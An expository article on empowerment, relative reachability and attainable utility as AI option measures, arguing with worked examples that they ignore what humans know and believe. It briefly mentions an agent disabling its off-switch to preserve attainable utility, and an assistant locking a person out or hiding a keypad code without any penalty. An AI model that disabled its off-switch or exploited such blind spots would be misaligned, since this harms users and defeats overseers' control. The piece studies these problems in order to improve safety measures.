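# Why empowerment and reachable-state metrics ignore what humans know and believe

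## What do empowerment, reachability and attainable utility measure?

An option measure is a formula that scores a situation by how many outcomes an agent could bring about from it. Researchers have proposed such formulas since 2005, at first for simulated animals and robots acting on their own behalf. Some now want to use them in AI systems that act for people. They argue that people's goals change and are hard to write down, but someone with many options can pursue most goals, so an AI could protect those options without learning the goals. The best-known measures are empowerment, relative reachability and attainable utility. They count physical options, meaning outcomes that some sequence of actions would bring about, whether or not the agent knows those actions would work.

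### States, actions and policies

In a simple example, Ruth lives in a flat with three rooms in a row: a kitchen on the left, a hall in the middle and a study on the right. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For now it records only which room Ruth is in, so there are three states. An *action* is something an agent can do in one time step. Ruth can go left, go right or stay put, and if she walks into a wall she stays in the same room.

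A *world model* describes the possible states and how actions change them. Its core is the transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In Ruth's flat, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. If the study door stuck half the time, the probability of reaching the study by going right from the hall would drop to 0.5. A *policy* is a rule that determines an agent's action in each situation, such as "go right until you are in the study, then stay".

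The *time horizon* is the number of future steps that a calculation covers. From the kitchen, Ruth can be in either of two rooms after one step, but in any of three after two steps. Anyone who scores her position has to pick the horizon first, because it affects the score.

A Markov decision process includes a reward function, which assigns a score to each action in each state, and a discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. It is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from the rewards it collects.

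### Empowerment

Empowerment, the oldest of these measures, comes from the field of artificial life. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed it in *Empowerment* to replace the utility functions that designers had to build and tweak separately for every system. They argued that the things that help a creature, such as more sugar around a bacterium, higher rank for a chimpanzee or more money for a person, all leave it able to do more. They also pointed to the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

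Counting moves is too crude in general. Two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different days. So Klyubin and colleagues borrowed from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and treated acting as sending a message. The choice of action goes in at one end, the later state comes out at the other, and the world in between is the channel. Mutual information is the amount that the output reveals about the input:

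$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is uncertainty in bits. $H(S')$ is how uncertain the later state is to somebody who has not seen the action, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is how uncertain it remains to somebody who has. Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action, a distribution written $p(a)$. Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the most information that a choice of input can carry to an output, over all ways of choosing the input. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what comes later:

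$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S' \mid s)$$

A box has four buttons, and each always lights a different lamp. If someone presses the buttons equally often, the uncertainty about which lamp will light is $H(S') = \log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Knowing which button was pressed removes that uncertainty, so $H(S' \mid A) = 0$ and empowerment is 2 bits. If the box is rewired so that all four buttons light the same lamp, the result is certain, so $H(S') = 0$ and empowerment is 0 bits.

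In a third wiring, every button lights one of the four lamps at random. The future is as varied as in the first case, but knowing which button was pressed doesn't help you predict the lamp. Both terms are 2 bits, so they cancel and empowerment is 0 again. That seems right, since a person at this box has many possible futures but no control over which one happens.

The maximum in the formula also matters. In the kitchen, Ruth's "left" and "stay" both leave her in the kitchen, and only "right" takes her to the hall. If she picked the three actions equally often, the mutual information would be about 0.92 bits. If she went right half the time, it would be 1 bit, which is the maximum and therefore her empowerment. *Empowerment*, an introductory survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), derives the general rule that when every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the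 number of distinguishable states within reach. At a horizon of one step, Ruth's empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit in the kitchen and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in the hall. At two steps, it is 1.58 bits in both rooms. When results are uncertain, this rule doesn't apply, and researchers use an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, to find the best $p(a)$.

For longer horizons, the input is a sequence of actions. An agent in a maze that can move in four directions or wait has $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible sequences of five actions. Even on a grid without walls, these end on at most 61 different squares, so empowerment is at most $\log_2 61$, or just under 6 bits. Walls reduce the number of squares the agent can reach, so dead ends score low and well-connected junctions score high.

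Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including ways the agent would never act. Salge and colleagues explicitly assume that whoever chooses the actions is not bound to any particular strategy. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do, and it does not drop because the agent is lazy or has settled habits.

The other feature is the channel's endpoint, which in the 2005 version is the agent's own sensor. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that you are able to make a certain neuron in your brain fire. This ability adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) accordingly describes empowerment as "the options available and visible to the organism". An option counts as visible if its result would register afterwards, even if the organism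 did not know beforehand that it could produce that result. Many later authors end the channel at the state of the world instead.

Empowerment was meant to provide intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent something sensible to do when nobody has set it a task. Salge and colleagues open with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and few decide this by simulating their future with and without it. Being prepared is a usable proxy for doing well, and empowerment measures how prepared an agent is. An agent driven by empowerment computes the score of each state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest. It does not act out the distribution over actions that achieves the maximum in empowerment's definition, so it might prefer to stand at the edge of a cliff, where jumping is an additional option, without ever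 jumping. With no other reward, agents of this kind have balanced simulated pendulums and kept a simulated bicycle upright. They also avoid getting stuck or destroyed, since an agent that can no longer affect anything it senses has an empowerment of zero.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) still uses this definition nearly unchanged and divides the bits by the energy spent to measure control per joule.

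### Relative reachability

AI safety researchers began studying options for a different reason: they were worried about side effects. A robot told to carry a box across a room as fast as it can may break a vase in its path, because whoever wrote its reward function didn't think of vases. Nobody can list every object the robot must not break, so Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that would cover the vase without mentioning it. Breaking a vase is irreversible, so it makes some states of the world permanently unreachable.

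They first define how reachable a state $y$ is from a state $x$:

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under the policy $\pi$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. A state the agent already occupies has reachability 1, a state it can never reach has 0, and distant states fall in between. With $\gamma_r = 1$ distance stops mattering, and $R$ is simply the best available chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability then compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline state $s'_t$, the state that would have obtained if the agent had held still:

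$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach, ignoring any that have become easier. The agent receives its task reward minus $\beta$ times this penalty, where the designer sets $\beta$.

From here on, "the assistant" means the AI system that an option measure scores or guides, which in this example is a household robot in Ruth's flat. Slamming the study door jams it permanently. A state now records whether the assistant is in the hall, kitchen or study and whether the door works, so there are six states. From the hall, with the door working, the assistant can reach all six. If it slams the door from the hall, it can reach only two, the hall and the kitchen with the door jammed. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the reachability of four of the six states drops from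 1 to 0, so the penalty is $4/6 \approx 0.67$. If it had walked into the kitchen instead, the penalty would have been 0, because it could walk back.

Averaging over all states improves on earlier methods, which checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline. Under that test, a single irreversible act brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking ninety-nine more. A hard rule against irreversible steps would also prevent an agent from making an omelette, because it has to break eggs. With a penalty instead, the agent can break them if the reward for the omelette is large enough.

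The choice of baseline affects which changes the agent is penalised for. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent is penalised even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, since eating is irreversible. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline causes a different problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt then puts it back and lets it break, because the vase broke in the baseline world. To avoid both problems, Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

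### Attainable utility

Reaching states is a thin notion of being able to do things. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. The attainable utility of a goal is the highest expected score on it that an agent could still obtain from a situation. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the assistant a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \dots$ besides its real task. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for $R_i$ once the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

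$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

The agent then maximises

$$r - \lambda\,\frac{P}{C}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the real task and $P$ is the penalty just defined. The scale $C$ is the sum of the $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$ and makes the units cancel. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the task earns 1 point, and the shortest route shoves a crate into a corner from which the assistant cannot pull it out. One auxiliary goal rewards having the crate under the window, and another rewards standing in the hall. Each has an attainable utility of 10 if the assistant waits. The shove cuts the attainable utility of the crate goal to 0 and leaves that of the hall goal at 10, so the penalty is 10. The scale is 20, and with $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in the experiments, the assistant loses $0.67 \times 10/20$, or about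 0.34 points. A longer route pushes the crate sideways, where the assistant can still reach it. This incurs almost no penalty, so the longer route scores higher unless it delays the reward a great deal.

Turner and colleagues were surprised by how little thought the auxiliary goals needed. They generated the goals at random, and in the crate task five such reward functions were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate. Q-learning, a standard method with no penalty, went straight for the goal and wedged the crate. Their explanation is that the ability to reach one goal correlates with the ability to reach others, so protecting a few arbitrary abilities also protects many that nobody listed. The experiments used small grid worlds, and the result will generalize only if that correlation holds elsewhere.

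The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that expects its operators to shut it down could increase what it can attain by disabling the off-switch. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In the tests, the full method passed all five tasks, while relative reachability, as first published, failed the off-switch and vase-rescue tasks. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and its disregard of gains, and expected it to pass with both changed. The two measures are closely related. If the agent has one auxiliary goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for being there, attainable utility roughly reduces to reachability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by replacing the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting $\lambda$ while the system runs.

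### Whose options?

Both of these penalties are, by design, calculated from the AI's own reach. Turner and colleagues imagine designers who write a faulty reward function, then notice the mistake and correct it. If the assistant has already smashed the factory equipment, the correction comes too late. An assistant that can still pursue many goals can pursue the right one once somebody supplies it, so people benefit indirectly.

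The proxy is often decent. A jammed study door, for example, is bad for both Ruth and the assistant. But suppose the assistant locks the kitchen while Ruth is in the hall and keeps the only key, so that she can no longer get in by herself. The assistant can unlock the door at any time, so with $\gamma_r = 1$ its relative reachability penalty is zero, and its attainable utilities change only because unlocking the door takes a moment. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that in general both penalties take the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise describes the futures that attainable utility preservation protects as "the agent's own options".

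Empowerment also began as a measure of an agent's own control. Its first proposed use in AI safety came in 2016, when Dario Amodei and others considered penalising an AI for its own empowerment, reasoning that a system with more control causes larger side effects. Turner and colleagues objected that the measured value depends on how a designer happens to encode the actions.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) applies the measure to a human who shares a world with a robot. Human empowerment is the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's sensors, and the robot chooses actions that raise it. In one simulation, a laser barrier stops the human from passing but doesn't harm the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and blocks it, and lower when the robot crowds the human and restricts their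 movement. By raising the human's empowerment, the robot ends up blocking the beam and staying out of the human's way, without being programmed to do either.

The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. Salge and Polani pair the law against harm with human empowerment, and the law of self-protection with the robot's empowerment. For obedience, they use the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors, which is high only when the robot stays where the human can influence it and responds predictably.

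They acknowledge that the robot has to identify the human in the scene and needs a model of what that human can do and perceive. They don't require a model of what the human knows. The calculation also misses harms that lie beyond its horizon. Looking a few steps ahead, it gives a higher score to stopping a bullet or preventing a fall into a pit. But many good rules, such as environmental laws, restrict what people may do now to prevent damage much later, and a short calculation counts only the restriction.

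### Why leave the goals out?

Goal-free scores are attractive because nobody has to specify human values. Asimov's laws depend on words like "harm", which lawyers still argue over and which a robot cannot easily connect to its sensor readings. Salge and Polani's approach needs only a model of what actions do. The main alternative is for an assistant to infer a person's goals from behaviour, which assumes that the person has stable goals. Heitzig and Potham cite work arguing that human goals keep changing and that behaviour does not uniquely determine them. Their own proposal, capability-based power, combines reachability with attainable utility. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) also avoids hand-written goals by using empowerment to evaluate AI agents, but concedes that optimising for empowerment could encourage gaming of the metric.

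*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post, makes the boldest case for empowerment. It argues that more health, wealth, knowledge and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so plans for very different goals look alike over a long enough horizon. An AI that maximises people's empowerment would therefore serve the long-term part of whatever they value, and would not need a detailed model of those values.

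Commenters on the post replied that such an AI would want you to accumulate resources and never spend them, and would have no particular attachment to your values. The post's author accepts that the measure favours saving, and suggests discounting the future at a human rate or using learned human values for the short term. This brings back some of the value learning that the proposal was meant to avoid. Salge and colleagues had already noted the underlying limit, which is that an agent maximising its own empowerment will not reach the state it wants if that state is not a highly empowered one. At a horizon of one step, an assistant that raises Ruth's score would steer her out of the study, where she wants to read, and into the hall.

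The post describes a related problem in grid-world experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and others, in which an assistant tried to widen the choices of a second agent, the leader. The assistant opened a door for the leader, and with a long enough horizon it moved aside to let the leader walk down a tunnel to a large reward. With a short horizon, it blocked the tunnel because the leader would have few choices inside it.

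Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) have since applied the idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it without any human ratings or guesses about what the programmer wanted. They cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of text was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch that stayed above a set level of probability and then stop. Predictable text is boilerplate, where the programmer decides little, and prediction usually fails where there is something to decide. This measure is looser than channel capacity because it depends on what programmers tend to write, not on a maximum over everything they could write.

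In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, a statistically significant result despite the small sample. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often, although it made 38% fewer. The setting also favored an option measure, because the participants were programmers who could read each short code suggestion on screen before deciding whether to accept it.

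## Where do these formulas leave out what a person knows?

If we calculate an option measure from Ruth's position instead of the assistant's, the score correctly falls when she can no longer get into the locked kitchen. But none of the three formulas contains a term for what she knows. A lock with a code is the simplest example.

### The keypad

Suppose the study door has a four-digit keypad. One of the 10,000 possible codes opens the door, and Ruth has one try, because a wrong code disables the keypad for good. The state records only whether the door is open or shut after her try.

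Each code has one certain result, and the two possible results are open and shut, so Ruth's empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The reachability of "open" (with $\gamma_r = 1$) is also 1, because one available policy, entering the right code, opens the door. If a goal gives 10 points for an open door, its attainable utility is 10. All three numbers are the same whether Ruth memorised the code this morning or has never seen it.

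If she has never seen the code, every possible code seems equally likely to her. Whichever one she types has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door, so her expected score on the goal is 0.001 points. An open door is a physical option for her either way, but it is a *usable option*, meaning an outcome that she knows of, understands and could bring about on purpose, only if she knows the code.

An assistant that knows the code therefore doesn't raise its score on any of these measures by telling Ruth. It also wouldn't lower its score by replacing an ordinary door handle with the keypad and keeping the code to itself. Ruth could get into the study in one step before the change, and one of her possible actions still gets her in, so the relative reachability penalty is zero even when calculated for Ruth.

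### The ideal chooser

Empowerment takes a maximum over distributions of actions, and the other two formulas take one over policies. To achieve 1 bit in the keypad case, Ruth would have to enter the right code half the time and a wrong code the other half, which nobody could do without knowing the code. If she picked a code at random, the mutual information would be about 0.0015 bits, but empowerment is the maximum, so it is still 1 bit.

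You can see the step at which her ignorance disappears by writing $c$ for the right code and treating all 10,000 codes as equally likely. Reachability picks the best action separately for each $c$. Averaged over the possible codes, it is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{c} \max_{a} P(\text{open} \mid a, c) = 1$$

Ruth has to pick her action without knowing $c$, so in her case the maximum belongs outside the sum:

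$$\max_{a} \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{c} P(\text{open} \mid a, c) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The probabilities are the same in both lines, and only the order of the two operations differs.

Klyubin and colleagues, who invented empowerment, deliberately idealised the chooser. They suggest imagining that somebody removes the agent's controller and studies the "empty shell" that is left, which is its body. This keeps the agent's habits out of the score, but it also leaves out a person's knowledge, which is part of the controller too. Their one restriction on the chooser is that it must fix the whole sequence of actions in advance, "blindly", without looking at the sensors along the way. This rules out feedback, but the chooser still knows what every sequence does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based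 Human Power*, allow feedback as well, and state that the maximising policy is only a device for scoring the situation and does not predict what the human will do.

Researchers in artificial intelligence met this problem long before anyone proposed an option measure. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a definition of "can" that a reasoning program could use. They said a person can bring about a result if some sequence of the person's outputs would produce it. They noticed that this makes ability depend on where the person is placed and not on what the person is like, and that it also depends heavily on what counts as an output. If the outputs are movements of the joints, anyone can jump over a building, since some movement of the joints would do it. If they are nerve signals to the muscles, the definition accounts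 for muscle weakness, but it still implies that anyone can ride a unicycle, since some sequence of signals would do it whether or not the person knows how.

Their last example is similar to the keypad. We want to say that somebody cannot dial the President's secret telephone number because they don't know it. To get this answer, McCarthy and Hayes had to imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and passes them to the part of the brain that holds the facts. The decisions are then the outputs, and the facts stay with the person. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that no single notion of "can" is best. Option measures treat the finished action as the output, so the calculation replaces the part that holds everything Ruth knows.

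The same thing happens when the score is an average of attainable utilities over many goals. In a short talk, Alexander Turner, who proposed attainable utility preservation and is known online as TurnTrout, described a person whom a dozen soldiers are about to shoot. The average is probably still high. Human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone watching, and the best policy for almost any goal starts with those twitches. Whether such a series exists is guesswork, but if it does, taking the maximum over policies counts it even though the prisoner won't find it. Turner concluded that a measure of power should count only opportunities that are "cognitively accessible" to the person.

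### The true dynamics

Krakovna and colleagues also give reachability in a form that a computer can work out one step at a time. For two different states $x$ and $y$,

$$R(x;y) = \gamma_r \max_{a} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, a)\, R(z;y)$$

The transition function $p$ describes how the world actually responds. The formula has no second function for Ruth's beliefs about where her actions lead. $R$ would be the same even if she were convinced that the study is on the left.

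Work on empowerment makes the same assumption. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes the agent as "equipped with complete knowledge of the environment dynamics". Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, computes capacity only after fixing the starting state and everything else that determines what an action will do, which in Ruth's case includes the code. Csaky then proves that, for any number of bits, there is an environment in which an agent has that much empowerment while its observations carry no information about the hidden state. In one example, a robot controls a light switch but never finds out whether a latch is open.

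Nobody knows the true dynamics of a real flat. The introductory survey by Salge and colleagues distinguishes an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate, which a poor world model can distort. When an assistant scores Ruth's situation, however, it uses its own model. Suppose Ruth knows the code and the assistant doesn't. If the assistant averages over the possible codes before it computes the capacity, every code she could enter has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door, so her action appears to make no difference and she scores 0 bits. If the assistant knows the code and she doesn't, she scores 1 bit. Both scores are wrong about Ruth because they depend on what the assistant knows. Subjective empowerment, a variant that uses the agent's own beliefs about what its actions do, is one attempt to fix this.

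### The list of states

Someone also has to decide which results count as different. In their first paper, Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too.

The choice of what to include in the state can affect empowerment more than everything else combined. Suppose the keypad has a display that keeps showing the code Ruth typed, and the modeller includes the display in the state. Each of the 10,000 codes now leads to a different state, so her empowerment rises from 1 bit to $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits, even though she is no better at opening the door.

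The model may also include distinctions that Ruth can't make. A wine shop with 500 bottles offers $\log_2 500$, or about 9 bits, if every bottle counts as a separate outcome. If she can only tell red from white, only 1 bit of that is a choice she could make deliberately. The modeller could merge the bottles into two states, but then an expert in the same shop would also score 1 bit. No single list of states suits both customers, because they differ in what they understand.

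Relative reachability depends directly on the list of states because it averages over all of them. Attainable utility depends on the list through its goals, which Turner and colleagues generated by giving each state a random reward between 0 and 1. Such a goal can reward a difference that no person would notice, and it can't reward one that the modeller left out.

### Shuffling the labels

The keypad is one case of something more general. Take any world, and shuffle which action does what. Let $\sigma$ be a one-to-one rule that assigns to each action $a$ the action whose effect it now has:

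$$p_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, \sigma(a))$$

For any distribution $p(a)$ in the old world, someone in the shuffled world can pick each action $a$ with probability $p(\sigma(a))$, so that every effect occurs exactly as often as before. Mutual information depends on how inputs pair with outputs, not on how the inputs are labeled, so it is unchanged. Undoing the shuffle gives the same result in reverse, so the maximum mutual information, which is the channel capacity, is equal in both worlds, and so is empowerment. The same argument covers longer horizons, with $\sigma$ applied to each action in the sequence.

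Shuffling the actions doesn't change reachability either. For any policy in the old world, the shuffled world has a policy that picks $a$ whenever the old one would have picked $\sigma(a)$. It passes through the same states with the same probabilities in the same number of steps, so the best chance of reaching each state is the same. The best attainable value is also the same for any goal that rewards states rather than action names.

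At each step, the proof replaces the old chooser with a new one who has already taken the shuffle into account, whereas a real person has to discover the shuffle. Suppose Ruth gets around her flat in an electric wheelchair with buttons for left, right and stay, and a repairer accidentally swaps the wires for left and right. In the kitchen, she presses "right" to get to the study, and the chair drives left into the wall. As long as she sticks to her old plan, she stays in the kitchen. Yet her empowerment there is still 1 bit at a horizon of one step and 1.58 bits at two, and the reachability of the study is still 1.

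Ruth would work out the shuffle after a press or two. It does little harm because there are only three buttons and a mistake causes only a soft bump. Changing the code on the keypad is also a shuffle, because the old and new codes swap effects and the other 9,998 work as before. Someone who relies on the old code now has no chance of opening the door, which is worse than the 1 in 10,000 chance a stranger has with a random guess.

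Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) ran into this problem in *First Contact*, where they wanted to train interfaces that turn a person's signals, such as hand gestures, into the actions of a computer or robot without being told what the person is trying to do. They first considered scoring an interface by the information that passes from the user's commands to the next state, but judged this insufficient because randomly permuting the keys of a QWERTY keyboard leaves that information unchanged. Each key still types exactly one character, so all of the about $4 \times 10^{26}$ arrangements of 26 letters get the same score, although almost all of them would be miserable to type on.

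Reddy and colleagues therefore added a second term, for the information that passes from the current state to the user's command. They assume that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses them. Across 540,000 examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing video games, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well people did their tasks. The score is useful, but it is far from a measure of what people understand. On an ideal keyboard, where every key always types its own character, the two terms add up to the entropy of the keypresses, so somebody hitting keys at random would score very well. The evidence for the combined score comes from people who were trying to complete tasks.

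Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a related theorem in which scrambling an interface preserves the information about a person's goal but reduces their chance of reaching it to zero.

A shuffle can't change the empowerment score because it leaves the set of available effects the same. An encoding can change the score if it changes what fits into one step. For example, if Ruth had a button that moved her two rooms to the right, her one-step empowerment in the kitchen would rise from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The shuffle result is therefore compatible with the objection by Turner and colleagues that empowerment is too sensitive to how a designer encodes the actions.

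### Does it help that empowerment ends at the sensors?

A defender of empowerment can reply that these criticisms apply to a later, simplified version, and that the original formula already included the agent's point of view because its channel ends at the agent's own sensors. Klyubin and colleagues write that it does not matter how much control an agent appears to have from a "god's eye view". Salge and colleagues explain that an agent has to sense its influence to be able to reproduce it.

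Measuring empowerment at a person's sensors leaves out effects she can't observe. If typing a code also moved a bolt inside a sealed cabinet in the basement, the version that ends at the state of the world could count the bolt, but the original, which ends at the sensors, would not. This doesn't help with the keypad, because Ruth can see whether the door has opened. There are two results she could see, so her empowerment measured at her sensors is still 1 bit.

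This is because the perception comes after the action. Mutual information is symmetric, so you can also write it as $H(A) - H(A \mid S')$, where $S'$ is the later sensor reading. In this form, it measures how much you can learn from the reading about which action somebody took. To act on purpose, Ruth needs to work out beforehand which action will produce the reading she wants. The score must depend on the situation if it is to guide behaviour, and Klyubin and colleagues interpret such a score as a capacity in which sender and receiver both know the relevant facts about the channel. If the code is among those facts, the calculation assumes that Ruth already knows it.

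They were aware of the issue and distinguish "objective" information about the state from "subjective" information, which is limited to what the agent's sensors have registered so far. But a formula can include a poor sensor and still assume perfect knowledge of the starting state. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby, 2017) calculates the capacity of the channel from actions to a partial, noisy sensor reading, but assumes throughout that the initial state is known.

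The better defence is that perception leads to knowledge over time. If wrong codes did no damage, Ruth could try them all. She would need about 5,000 attempts on average, and at five seconds each she would be in the study after roughly seven hours. She would then know the code, and the open door would be a usable option. When people can experiment quickly and safely, they can often learn to produce the results they can perceive, so the original definition is a fair approximation. It fails when there is only one try, when mistakes are permanent, or when there are far too many actions to test. Concern about permanent mistakes is what led safety researchers to study options.

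A person can also perceive a result without understanding it. Two contracts in a language Ruth can't read produce different patterns on her retina, so they count as two outcomes for a channel that ends at her eyes.

### Four gaps between physical and usable options

A physical option can fail to be usable in several ways, and they call for different help.

Ruth may not know that the option exists. Suppose her local council refunds part of the heating bill of anyone who sends in a certain form, and she has never heard of the scheme. An ideal chooser in her place could get the refund by filling in the form and posting it. Ruth won't ask anyone about the scheme, because it has never crossed her mind.

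In other cases, Ruth knows what is possible but not how to do it. When her boiler goes out, she knows that boilers can be relit, but not which knob to hold down while she presses the igniter. The keypad is another example. The maximum hides this gap as it did the last one, by supplying the right actions. But Ruth is better off than with the refund, because she knows what she is missing and can ring a neighbour.

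Ruth may also be wrong about what an action does. Her phone is full, and she deletes her holiday photos from it because she believes the copies on her laptop are safe. The two devices are synchronised, so the copies vanish too. She could physically have freed up the phone and kept the photos by switching off synchronisation first. The formulas count that option because they use the true dynamics, but she acted on a mistaken version of them. A false belief can be worse than ignorance here, because someone who didn't know what deleting would do might have asked or left the photos alone, while Ruth saw no reason to do either.

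Finally, a person may predict a result correctly without understanding what it means for her. Ruth is renewing her mortgage and has to choose between a fixed rate and one that follows the central bank's. She knows about both options, how to choose either, and what the confirmation letter will say. She doesn't see that if she chooses the variable rate and it rises by two percentage points, her monthly payment will go up by more than she has left over at the end of the month. The modeller lists two outcomes, so she scores 1 bit. One sentence from the assistant would have been enough to get the boiler relit, but Ruth already has the terms of both loans, and somebody would have to work through her budget with her before the choice was really hers.

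## Is an option you do not know about still an option?

Philosophers were debating whether people have options they don't know about well before anyone proposed a measure of options. Some ask what it takes to be able to do something, and others what it takes to be free to do it. On one long-standing view, a person who doesn't know how to use an option still has it and only lacks information.

### Maisy and the safe

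Maisy wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination, which is 448-961-5237. She can dial those ten digits, and doing so would open the safe, yet most people would say she can't open it. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, borrows this case from the philosopher Erik Carlson and argues that "can" has two meanings here. Maisy can open the safe *effectively*, because a decision she could make, to dial that number, would open it, but she can't open it *transparently*, because she doesn't know which decision that is.

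People use both meanings in everyday speech. If Charley can play the Moonlight Sonata and it is Eddie's favourite piece, then in one sense Charley can play Eddie's favourite piece, even if he doesn't know what Eddie likes. When people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they mean it in the effective sense, since they don't think he can choose to run exactly that time.

A physical option is close to an effective ability, but a usable option is not the same as a transparent ability, as an example from Schwarz shows. Dotty is alone in a room with one door, which is unlocked, but she believes it is locked. Schwarz thinks she plainly can open it, since she would only have to decide to. His definition of transparent ability therefore doesn't require her to know that she can succeed. It requires her to know what she would have to do if opening the door were possible, and she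 meets this condition because she knows how doors work.

Another version of the room has three doors. One is unlocked, but an alarm locks it if Dotty tries a wrong door first. If she thinks all three are locked, she could get out only by luck, and Schwarz says she no longer has the transparent ability to leave. She does have that ability in the one-door room, but she may still sit there all night. Leaving that room is not a usable option for her, because the definition requires that the person knows of the outcome.

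### Would she succeed if she tried?

An older and simpler account says that you can do whatever you would do if you tried. Maisy would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, so on this account she can't open it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), revised in 2025, calls this the conditional analysis and collects the standard objections. One comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagines a person with a pathological aversion to small red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she is unable to choose to. The account can also deny an ability that someone has, as when a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, though she presumably had the ability to make it.

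Suppose the first number Maisy would try is, by luck, the right one. She would open the safe if she tried, but Schwarz denies that this gives her the ability in the sense that matters. Mele (2003), in *Agents' abilities*, distinguishes simple ability, the ability to do something intentionally, and a more reliable ability that goes with promising. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but not the reliable ability needed to promise it.

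The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Romy Jaster that addresses much of this. In a simplified version, you have an ability if you succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which you intend to. Maisy succeeds when her first guess is lucky but fails in nearly all other situations, whereas the golfer succeeds in most.

Not every philosopher accepts that ability has a separate, controlled sense. Schwarz admits that it sounds odd to say someone was unable to do what she has just done. His best argument for the controlled sense is about advice. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy and you know the combination, you can sensibly tell Maisy to dial 448-961-5237. Just telling her to open the safe would be useless, because she doesn't know how to follow that advice.

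The same issue comes up in ethics with objective consequentialism, the theory that you ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, argues that the theory asks for something people can't do, because they don't know which action that is. She compares this to playing chess against the world champion Anatoly Karpov. She can make every move in some series that would beat him, but she can't beat him. Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, doubts that we really are unable to produce the best consequences. Andrić (2016) returned to the argument, so it is hardly settled.

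If some series of moves would beat Karpov, the attainable utility of beating him is as high for Howard-Snyder as for a grandmaster.

### Three axioms for counting

Economists approached the question by trying to rank *opportunity sets*, the sets of options from which a person can choose one, by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that only one ranking satisfies three plausible axioms.

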